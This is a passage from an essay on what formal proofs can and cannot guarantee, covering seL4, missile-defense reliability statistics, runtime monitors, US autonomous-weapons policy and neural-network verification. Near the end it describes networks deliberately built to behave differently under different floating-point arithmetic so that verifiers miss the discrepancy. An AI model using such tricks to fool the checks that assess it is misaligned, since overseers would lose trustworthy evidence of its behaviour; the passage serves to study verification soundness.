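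The column for false assumptions about the environment is empty partly because the same failure can be classified in two ways. A verified server may assume that the shim layer delivers each packet intact. If it doesn't, an engineer will call this a bug in the shim, but in the server's proof it is a false assumption about the environment. The column is also empty because ciphers and compilers depend on relatively few facts about the physical world. The Patriot's clock error would belong in this column if the system had been verified.

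Assumptions about how people will use a program are easy to get wrong in the same way. Verifiers often write a harness, a short program that calls the code they want to check, and then prove that nothing goes wrong when the harness runs. *Pre-QED* (2026) illustrates this with a small library for reading data. The library's harness opens some data, reads up to 64 bytes from the start, and stops. An automatic prover showed that this doesn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes.

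The library limits each read to the total length of the data, when it should limit it to what is left. If the data is 100 bytes long and the first read takes 64, only 36 remain, but the library lets a second read take another 64 and run 28 bytes past the end. The proof is valid for programs that read once, but hardly any program that uses such a library reads only once.

Mistakes in harnesses seem to be fairly common. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) studied open-source projects that use bounded model checking, which examines every run of a program up to some limit. It found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects.

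### The seL4 kernel and the helicopter trials

The operating system kernel seL4 is the strongest case for formal verification. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the original proof and the tools for it. They proved that the kernel's C code meets a specification of everything it should do, and the work uncovered 144 bugs that testing had missed. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists later proofs that the compiled binary is correct, that the kernel enforces its access rules, and that it prevents information from flowing where it shouldn't.

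The proofs about the seL4 kernel don't cover, among other things, the code that starts the machine or leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors. It let an ordinary program work out the contents of the kernel's memory from small differences in how long the processor took to fetch data. The developers of seL4 had to add a defense to the Intel version. Meltdown didn't show any of the theorems to be false, because the proof about information flow was for a different kind of processor and its model of the machine left out timing.

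The most realistic test of seL4 came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2012 to 2017. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4 so that the kernel kept important functions apart from less trustworthy ones, such as the camera software.

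DARPA then hired professional attackers to test the helicopter, a trial Kevin Hartnett described in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016). At the start of the program, the attackers could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. In the summer of 2015, they had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version and began with access to one part of its computer, more than a real enemy would normally have. They failed to break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

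In February 2017, a helicopter flew over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Gerwin Klein and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

This is impressive evidence of a kind that the studies of bugs can't provide, because somebody competent was trying to make a complete system fail. It is harder to say how much credit the proofs deserve. The engineers had also redesigned the software so that a break-in at one point would not spread, and nobody tested a helicopter with the same design and an unverified kernel. Six weeks is also short compared with the life of an aircraft. The requirement was narrow too, namely that an attacker who controls one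 part of the computer must not be able to interfere with the others. It suits a proof well because people can state it precisely without predicting what the attacker will try.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Anyone who counts only the failures that somebody found will get a distorted picture, and the distortions go in both directions.

Verified systems attract people who want to break them, since a bug in a library described as verified draws publicity. Fonseca's team chose IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar because they had proofs, and few people would spend eight months on an unverified research prototype of the same size. But the three are research systems, with few users to find any remaining bugs. Wrong specifications are probably also undercounted because, unlike crashes, they can go unnoticed when the program itself is correct, as libcrux's did from August 2024 until Kobeissi read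 it.

A list of failures also omits the bugs that verifiers removed before they could harm anyone, such as the 144 in seL4. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a recent example in a program that produces a long stream of pseudorandom bytes in several installments. If an installment began partway through an eight-byte block, the program wrote the following blocks over the bytes it had just produced. Requests for the whole stream at once worked correctly, so simple tests would not have caught the bug. An AI agent could not complete the proof for installments that start partway through a block, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

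Bhargavan reports in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that verifying libcrux uncovered KyberSlash, a flaw in several widely used programs written by others. The flaw leaks secret information through the time a division takes.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large campaign to verify the code that comes with the Rust language found no new memory safety vulnerabilities. It did find that some bit-shifting operations gave incorrect results and that some safety documentation was missing or misleading. The paper attributes the lack of vulnerabilities to good existing tests and argues that the proofs are valuable because they cover every input. Even if that is true, people may put work into proving well-tested code correct and see no difference in how the software behaves.

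The most serious omission is a comparison with the rate of vulnerabilities in ordinary cryptographic libraries. Bernstein cites a 2021 study of eight such libraries, which found 0.45 publicly reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines added to NSS and 1.19 per thousand added to OpenSSL. At those rates, a library the size of HACL*, 135,000 lines, would have had 61 to 160 vulnerabilities. Counting only the 27 percent of vulnerabilities that the study classed as cryptographic gives 17 to 44. Bhargavan speaks of "several bugs" in nine years. The comparison is very rough, since he was describing his own project, machine-generated code tends to be long, and far more people have attacked OpenSSL. Still, those causes are unlikely to explain all of so large a difference.

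### Smith, Fetzer and De Millo against the record

Smith predicted that systems would always encounter events their designers had not anticipated, like the moonrise that set off a false missile warning, and in a sense they have. Nobody who proved the Wi-Fi handshake secure considered that a key might be installed twice, and nobody who verified kernels before 2018 seems to have anticipated Meltdown. The record clearly supports the weak reading of his argument, that a proof alone is never enough.

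Unlike Thule, most of the failures in the table happened because people had proved one part of a system and not the part next to it. Someone could have found these gaps in advance by checking a list of what the proofs covered. Fonseca's team built tests aimed at those boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. More proof and more testing can remove failures of this kind. CompCert and the helicopter are evidence against the strong reading, that no proof can give anyone confidence in a real system.

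Smith's defenders could fairly answer that this record covers the systems that are easiest to specify. People verify ciphers, compilers and kernels because they can say exactly what these should do. Ciphers even have published standards, though Cryspen's specification still misstated one in two places. Smith himself expected models to work better in systematic domains like these. Nobody has verified a missile warning system and then run it for twenty years, so the record contains no direct evidence about the systems that worried him most.

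The gap Fetzer described between a program's text and the physical machine caused few of the 32 failures in the table. None occurred because a circuit departed from its description. In a few cases the description itself was wrong or incomplete, as with libcrux's multiplication instruction and CompCert's 16-bit field. These are examples of Fetzer's gap, but people can correct a description once they notice the mistake. He remains right that verification is not a guarantee, but his claim that people have little to gain from it is hard to reconcile with a test in which the verified compiler was the only one that eventually stopped producing wrong code.

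De Millo and colleagues predicted that verifiers would never finish a proof of a real program, and that nobody would have reason to believe a proof that people don't read. CompCert and seL4 count against both predictions. Hardly anyone has read their proofs, yet researchers who looked for bugs found almost all of them in parts the proofs did not cover. The cost of verification is also falling quickly. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) note in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that seL4 and CompCert each took many person-years. In August 2026, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* described an AI system that took 11.4 hours and $466.99 to write the internal specifications and proofs for a cryptographic library already in use. People still had to supply the top-level specifications, and the proofs did not cover the versions of the code that use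 special processor instructions, which is where some of libcrux's bugs were.

The 1979 paper was more accurate about where the difficulty would lie. As its objection about user interfaces and error messages suggested, most of the failures since then have been in the code around the algorithms: a wrapper that mishandled an error, a parser that used the size stated in a file without checking it, and a shim that lost data. Libcrux's false lemma is close to what De Millo and colleagues feared about proofs that nobody reads. It stayed in the library for almost a year, in a module marked as fully verified, because nobody had read it carefully or set a computer to check it.

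## How much confidence a proof adds when a system cannot be tried in use

People trust CompCert and seL4 partly because, after the proofs, others spent years running the software and trying to break it. Smith called a proof added insurance on top of such experience, but missile defense software was never going to have that experience. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) concluded that nobody would ever trust the software, because actual use could not confirm that it was correct. McCarthy answered in *Computing for SDI* that engineers could build simulated environments harsher than anything they expected in reality. He added that many existing programs have parts for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and that engineers have ways of making those parts reliable.

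### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same chance `p` of failing in every trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it gets through `n` trials without failing is `(1 − p)^n`. If `p` is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of `p` that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time, so the largest value left is the one for which

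`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

Taking natural logarithms gives `n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05`, which is very close to −3. For small `p`, `ln(1 − p)` is about `−p`, and so

`p ≈ 3/n`

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. (It doesn't quite mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower. That would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the trials.)

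For very small `n` the shortcut is inaccurate, but the exact equation still holds. If a missile defense had stopped one real attack, the limit would be 95 percent. With no real attacks it is 100 percent, so the record does not rule out any failure rate. Strictly speaking, changing the software also restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

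The limit applies only if the trials resemble the cases that the system will face, in the right proportions. After 3,000 clean simulated battles, the limit is 0.1 percent for battles that come out of that simulator. Smith's objection was that a simulator contains only what its builders put into their model. Suppose that one real attack in five would include something the simulator can't produce, and that nobody knows how the software would cope. The limit for real attacks is then

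`0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2008`

or about 20 percent. A million more simulated battles would barely change it.

McCarthy's harsher simulations would help if software that survived a hard test were guaranteed to survive an easier one, but Parnas had already explained, by comparing software with steel beams, why there is no such guarantee. Designers can also make a simulated attack harsher only in ways they think of. The false alarm at Thule involved no missiles, so it would not have counted as harsh by their standards.

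An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing which attack the software faces. Suppose one attack pattern in a million defeats the software. Random trials would almost certainly miss it. A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for a telephone network, but an enemy who discovers the pattern will use it every time. In this respect a proof is better than any amount of random testing, because it covers every attack that its model can describe.

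McCarthy also noted that the enemy's devices for getting past the defense would depend on programs that are hard to debug. This is a fair point, since Soviet engineers couldn't rehearse against the real defense either. But this difficulty makes the outcome uncertain for both sides, and that uncertainty is more useful for deterring an attack than for stopping one.

### Possibly perfect software

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The primary system depends on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the target was at most one failure in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler.

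Even if both systems failed only once in 1,000 demands, experiments with independently written programs show that it would be unsafe to multiply those rates and expect the systems to fail together once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and one that causes the first program to fail is more likely to cause the second to fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that the more complex system's failure rate can instead be multiplied by the probability that the simpler system contains any fault that could ever make it fail.

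A "perfect" system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, so it will never fail critically, however long people use it. The word is "perfect" rather than "correct" because correctness is relative to detailed requirements, which are often wrong, whereas perfection is relative to what the critical requirements should have been. A system is "possibly perfect" if it might be perfect but nobody is certain.

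Let `a` be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and `b` the chance that the simple one is imperfect.

1. The reactor stays on when it shouldn't only if both systems fail.
2. The simple system can fail only if it is imperfect. So the chance that both fail is no greater than the chance that the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. Whether the simple system is imperfect depends on how people built it and not on which demand happens to arrive. If `a` and `b` are known, the two events are therefore independent, and the chance of both is `a × b`.

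If `a` is 1 in 1,000 and `b` is 1 in 100, the reactor fails to shut down at most once in 100,000 demands. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary system does.

`b` can be understood as the proportion of faulty programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job by the same methods. Rushby explains in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that the more verification a program has had, the more likely it is to be perfect. A correctness proof is a strong form of verification, but Littlewood and Rushby list it beside tests that found no failures and high confidence that the formal specification captures the critical properties. Without that confidence, even a flawless proof may lower `b` only a little.

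*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* points out that the probability of perfection is also useful for a single system that has to work for its whole life. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without failing, whereas a program with a 90 percent chance of being perfect has at least a 90 percent chance of getting through any number. The second kind of assurance is closer to what a missile defense would need, because there would be no chance to fix it after its first failure.

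Nobody knows `a` and `b` exactly, and one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers have understood the problem. If they have, `a` is 0.001 and `b` is 0.01. If they have not, both teams have missed the same thing, `a` is 0.1, and the backup is certainly imperfect, so `b` is 1. Averaging `a` and `b` separately and then multiplying gives a failure chance of about 0.12 percent. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then average, which gives 1 percent, more than eight times as high.

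Leveson objects to the whole probabilistic approach because software failures are not random events like a bearing wearing out. Littlewood and Rushby can reply that the randomness comes from which demand arrives and which program the developers happened to write. I see no problem with that reply for a reactor, because its emergencies don't depend on anyone studying the code.

 It is weaker for a missile defense, where an enemy chooses the demand.

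Leveson also argues that parts that each work as specified can combine into an unsafe system. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile as part of a planned test. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature. The planners had assumed that the aircraft would fire the missile the pilot selected, and a proof that the software met its specification would not have made that assumption true.

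### The doubt that a proof leaves

Let `E` again stand for the environment assumptions. The chance of failure has two parts:

`P(failure) = P(E true) × P(failure if E true) + P(E false) × P(failure if E false)`

A proof reduces only the chance that a system fails when the proof's assumptions are true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an assumption is false, and a 50 percent chance that the system fails if it is. The chance of failure from a false assumption is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 percent, so the overall chance of failure is at least 5 percent, however certain the proof is.

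The proof may still be well worth having. If the unproved software had a 20 percent chance of failing even with every assumption true, its total chance of failure would be 23 percent. A proof that cut the 20 percent to 1 percent would bring the total down to 5.9 percent. After that, perfecting the proof could lower the total by only another 0.9 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the assumption would lower it by about 2.5.

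Small doubts about a proof's assumptions can easily add up. If a proof depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 99 percent likely to be true, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is false.

Trials in real use can reduce this doubt quickly. Suppose the system in the same example, with a perfect proof, gets through five real trials. If the assumption were false, that would happen only once in 32 times. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the assumption is false drops from 10 percent to about 0.35 percent, and the chance of failure next time drops from 5 percent to about 0.17 percent. Without a proof or any other prior evidence, five clean trials leave a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 45 percent on the chance of failure. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they show that a proof can make a few trials far more informative, because it leaves fewer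 explanations for a failure.

This gives Smith's phrase "added insurance" a more generous meaning than he probably intended. It still doesn't justify confidence in missile defense, which could not have even five real trials. An enemy might also save his best decoy for the war, so that an assumption that had held in every trial failed during a real attack.

### Assurance cases

If most of the remaining doubt is about assumptions, somebody should have to justify them. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use, with the evidence for each step. It divides a claim about the world into smaller claims until each rests on a proof, a test, a measurement or somebody's judgment.

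For the Patriot, the main claim might have been that the radar always searches the right area. One supporting claim, which a proof could establish, would be that the software places the search window within 60 meters of the correct position during its first eight hours of running. Another would be that crews restart the computer at least every eight hours. A reviewer would have asked for evidence that crews did this, and Army officials had none.

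Leveson thinks manufacturers must tell their customers what a safety analysis assumed about how the system will be used and maintained, and must hear back about how it performs. An assurance case is a natural place to record this information.

People writing a safety case can defend only the assumptions they have noticed. Littlewood and Rushby allow that the critical properties stated in the case may themselves be wrong, so that an event everyone later recognizes as a failure violates none of them. The people who write a case also usually want it approved, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for objections.

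An enemy can change his decoys in response to what he learns about a missile defense, so evidence about them can go out of date. Reactor designers don't face this difficulty to the same degree. If the case for trusting the defense were open enough for outsiders to criticize, the enemy could learn from it which assumptions to attack. Keeping it secret protects the assumptions but leaves fewer people to find the false ones.

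### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a device or program that checks a system while it operates and responds if a stated condition fails. Airplanes sometimes use simple monitors to check complex subsystems, and some pacemakers have a purely hardware "safety core" behind their more complex software. A simple monitor is a good candidate for being possibly perfect, and verifiers may be able to prove it correct even when the system it checks is far too complicated to prove correct.

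Monitors can also check environment assumptions. For the Patriot, a timer that warned the crew after eight hours would have been enough. The assumption at Thule that each radar echo returns before the next pulse is harder to check, but the radar could test it by briefly stopping transmission. Echoes from objects within its range would end within a few hundredths of a second, while echoes from the moon would continue for about two and a half seconds. The monitor would need no information about the moon, but its designers would first have to write down the assumption.

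Detecting a problem helps only if the system can then do something safe. A reactor can shut down, but a missile defense that stands down during an attack lets the warheads through, and one that carries on may be firing at nothing. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish failures of omission, in which a system doesn't act when it should, from failures of commission, in which it acts when it shouldn't. Adding a second system that can act alone makes failures of omission rarer but may make failures of commission more common. With about 90 seconds to hit a climbing missile, a person would have little time to judge which kind of failure was about to happen.

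An enemy could exploit the monitor. If the defense pauses when an assumption is broken, the enemy has a reason to break one. The enemy could also build decoys that satisfy every condition the monitor checks.

A monitor may also depend on the same faulty data as the system it checks. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a warning that sensor-data processing can be a single point of failure, even in an aircraft with independently designed backups elsewhere.

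### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. These must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

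The directive uses "verification" in its wider engineering sense, which covers any suitable way of checking a product against its requirements. A contractor could offer a correctness proof as part of the evidence, but the directive doesn't require one. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so there is no figure to compare with 3/`n`.

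The paper does consider the assumptions. Its definition of failure includes decoys, false signals and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as coding errors. Before the military fields a new autonomous weapon, officials normally have to confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, its input data and the way people use it. With a rule like that, properly enforced, someone might have noticed the Patriot's long running times.

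That confirmation is part of a special review by senior officials, and the directive exempts some weapons from the review. One exempt group, which is close to missile defense, consists of systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, fire only at objects such as missiles, and have an operator who can intervene. These systems must still meet the directive's general rules on verification and testing.

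Congress may turn much of this into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, repeats most of the directive's testing rules and, like the directive, does not require formal proof. Each approval would expire after three years, which is sensible because assumptions go out of date. But the bill's testing rules apply only to weapons covered by its general policy, which excludes operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or overwhelming attacks. As introduced, the bill therefore appears to require less testing of missile defenses than the directive does.

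In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted largely the same language for its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the committee's draft with the version that the full House had passed. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

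In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who review and approve defenses against drones to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Delay is a risk for a base that hostile drones can already reach. But if officials saved time by cutting 300 realistic trials to 30, the upper limit on the failure rate after trials with no failures would rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

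## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Programmers would have chosen the commands in even the largest missile defense program, whereas the designers of a neural network choose only its general layout. The network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, a computer runs the network on examples that people have labeled with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "truck", and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until most of the network's answers match the labels.

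Smith's problem is harder to see in a trained network. Anyone could read the invented warning program's assumption that every object is a missile, a meteor or an aurora, but a network trained on radar recordings contains no such line. If the recordings included a few moonrises, the network may process the moon's echoes correctly, but nobody can find out by reading its parameters. The specification is usually missing too. For example, nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixel values, which photographs show a truck, which is generally why people train a network to recognize them.

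### Robustness

People who verify networks therefore prove more modest properties. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. If `f(x)` is the network's answer for the input `x`, the property is

`for every x′: if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)`

For a picture, `x` is the list of pixel values, and `|x′ − x|` is usually the largest change to any one of them. The ε-ball around `x` is the set of inputs within distance ε of it. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 every pixel can become up to eight steps lighter or darker, independently of the others.

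Researchers became interested in proving that networks are robust to small input changes after discovering that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mistake one object for another. Ruling out such changes takes a proof that covers every allowed version of a picture, because there are too many to test. A small color picture has 3,072 values, and even with only three choices for each, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits.

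But the formula doesn't include the right answer. A network that answers "missile" to every input is perfectly robust, much as the program that set all its variables to 0 met the specification for multiplication. Researchers therefore count a test picture only if the network is proved robust on it and also gives it the correct label, which people have to supply for each picture. The share of test pictures that meet both conditions is the network's certified accuracy.

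### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers study are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, but otherwise passes on 0. Here is a network with one input, two such units and a final score:

```
h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
s  = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5
```

The network's answer is "yes" if `s` is above 0 and "no" otherwise. For `x` = 2 the units give 2 and 1, so `s` is 0.5 and the answer is "yes". To prove that the answer stays "yes" throughout an ε-ball, a verifier can use interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value each quantity could take.

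| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| `h₁` | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| `h₂` | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| `s` | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

The lowest possible `s` comes from the lowest `h₁` and the highest `h₂`. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.9 − 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is above 0, so the property is proved. For ε = 0.5 the range includes negative numbers, so the verifier can't determine whether the answer ever changes.

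In fact it never does. Whenever `x` is at least 1, `h₁ − h₂` is `x − (x − 1)`, or 1, so `s` is exactly 0.5. The bounds are too loose because they combine `h₁` at `x` = 1.5 with `h₂` at `x` = 2.5, and `x` can't have both values at once. Cutting the range of `x` into three equal pieces and bounding each separately solves the problem, since the lower bound on `s` is then at least 0.16 in every piece. Better tools also track how each unit depends on `x`, so that the two `x`'s cancel. With ε = 1.7 the property is false, and a verifier can show this with the counterexample `x` = 0.4, where `s` is −0.1.

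Splitting the input range into pieces is easy for one input but impractical for 3,072. Verifiers can instead split on whether each ReLU unit passes its sum on or outputs 0, because the network is a linear formula once that is fixed for every unit. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units. Two units have at most four combinations, while 300 have up to about 2 × 10^90. Much of the skill in verification is in showing that most units can't switch within the ball, so they don't need to be split on.

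### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known verified networks belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, which *DeepSafe* (2017) describes as a next-generation collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers first computed the system's advice as a huge table, then trained 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each to imitate the table in far less memory. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores a gentle left turn, a sharp left turn, a gentle right turn, a sharp right turn and doing nothing, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

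People could write a specification for this task because they understood it before anyone trained a network to do it. One property, for example, is that the network never advises doing nothing when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties and checked them with a new verifier, introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). Some of the checks took days and some never finished. In 2026 the best tools settled all 186 standard combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

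A counterexample may mean that the network gives bad advice or that the property rules out some good advice, and an expert has to examine the encounter to decide which. This is what Smith meant by relative consistency. The properties also fall well short of the requirement that aircraft don't collide. Proving that would take assumptions about how aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and whether the aircraft follows the advice, much like the assumptions in McCarthy's control tower.

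### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on six groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies.

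| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice in specified encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Right answer throughout a region around paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label in an ε-ball | 0 | 36 | 9 |
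| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label for ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, which presumably leaves few units able to switch. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply computed quantities together, which makes bounds loosen quickly. The test's designers had already shrunk the networks to make them easier to verify.

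Networks trained to be provably robust are also less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, ordinary networks classify well over 95 percent correctly. One of the competition's networks, trained so that verifiers could prove it robust at ε = 2/255, classified 83.5 percent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66 percent. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design had an accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent.

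The results for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. The prediction held against the 20 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and against the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 for 20 of 50. These results are not strict proofs, because one step uses an error estimate obtained by sampling and doubled for safety. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem checked in Lean to a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but it takes its error estimates from recorded runs and offers no formal guarantee for all inputs. The largest language models have a trillion parameters or more, over ten million times as many as the competition's transformers.

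An answer of "proved" is also less trustworthy here than in Lean. A network verifier usually gives only its answer, without a proof that a separate checker could verify, although the organizers hope to require one eventually. A false "proved" is detected only if someone has a counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back one up, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which Claude wrote over two months under two developers' direction, had no such errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of those problems had filtered out cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" too readily would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, though its transformer results may still be a real advance.

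### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. So 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 if the machine works from left to right, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can defeat a proved guarantee. They dimmed a photograph until a verifier only just declared the network robust around it, meaning that every picture within a set distance would get the same label. The network is nearly tied between two labels on some picture within that distance, and tiny random changes to that picture may be enough to change its label. The researchers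 tried 32 pictures from each of two collections, with five standard ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture within the supposedly safe distance that the network labeled differently.

The dimmed pictures were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes the same kind of failure around unaltered test pictures. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the rounding error is always smaller than that margin. A sound verifier must also bound the rounding errors, which depend on exactly how the deployed network does its arithmetic.

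Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this is not enough. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers and found none that was reliable for networks as people actually run them. They built networks that behave differently depending on the machine's arithmetic. One labeled 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit, and verifiers working in 64 bits did not detect the difference. The order of additions can also change the result, and on a graphics processor that order can vary from one run to the next.

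Rounding is probably a minor problem for an honestly trained network, since it changes the answer only when the decision is almost tied. It is a serious problem if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier, because they can make the discrepancy it causes as large as they like.

Later tools have solved the problem only in restricted cases. A verifier can give a sound guarantee for a machine that always does the same arithmetic in the same order, provided the verifier follows that order exactly. Networks that use only suitably restricted whole numbers can avoid rounding. The problem is still open in all other cases. The 2026 competition tested every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results could differ in another.

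This is a version of the gap Fetzer described between a program and the machine that runs it, although here every circuit works as designed. Hoare's toy machine had the same problem with overflow.

### Nearby pixels and the same object

Even with exact arithmetic, a sound proof that covers an ε-ball around an image can exclude ordinary changes to that image. Suppose a camera photographs a dark truck against a bright sky, moves slightly, and photographs it again. Some pixels along the truck's edge now show sky instead of truck, and their values may change by 200 steps out of 255. If the ε-ball around the first photograph allows each value to change by at most eight steps, it does not contain the second photograph, though both clearly show the same truck. Nearly all the images in the ball are the first photograph with faint static added.

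The indoor recognition problems in the table come closer to what people want. Their designers used a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel could change as the camera moved. But these movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimeter.

Another group of problems in the competition uses two networks. One is trained to generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and the other estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate is approximately right for every picture the generator can make within a small range of settings. The winning tool proved the property in 8 of these 21 problems and disproved it in 12. This set of pictures describes "the same object seen again" much better than an ε-ball does, but someone has to trust that the pictures resemble what a real camera would record. The generator is a model in Smith's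 sense, and it too was learned in training rather than written down.

With text, the ball can be very small. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues allowed those numbers to vary. By their calibration, ε was only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different text, so the ball around a sentence contains no other sentence. The guarantee therefore covers one real input and many sets of numbers that no text produces. On a smaller model, they found that five paraphrases of a sentence could be spread up to 3,500 times as widely as the ball.

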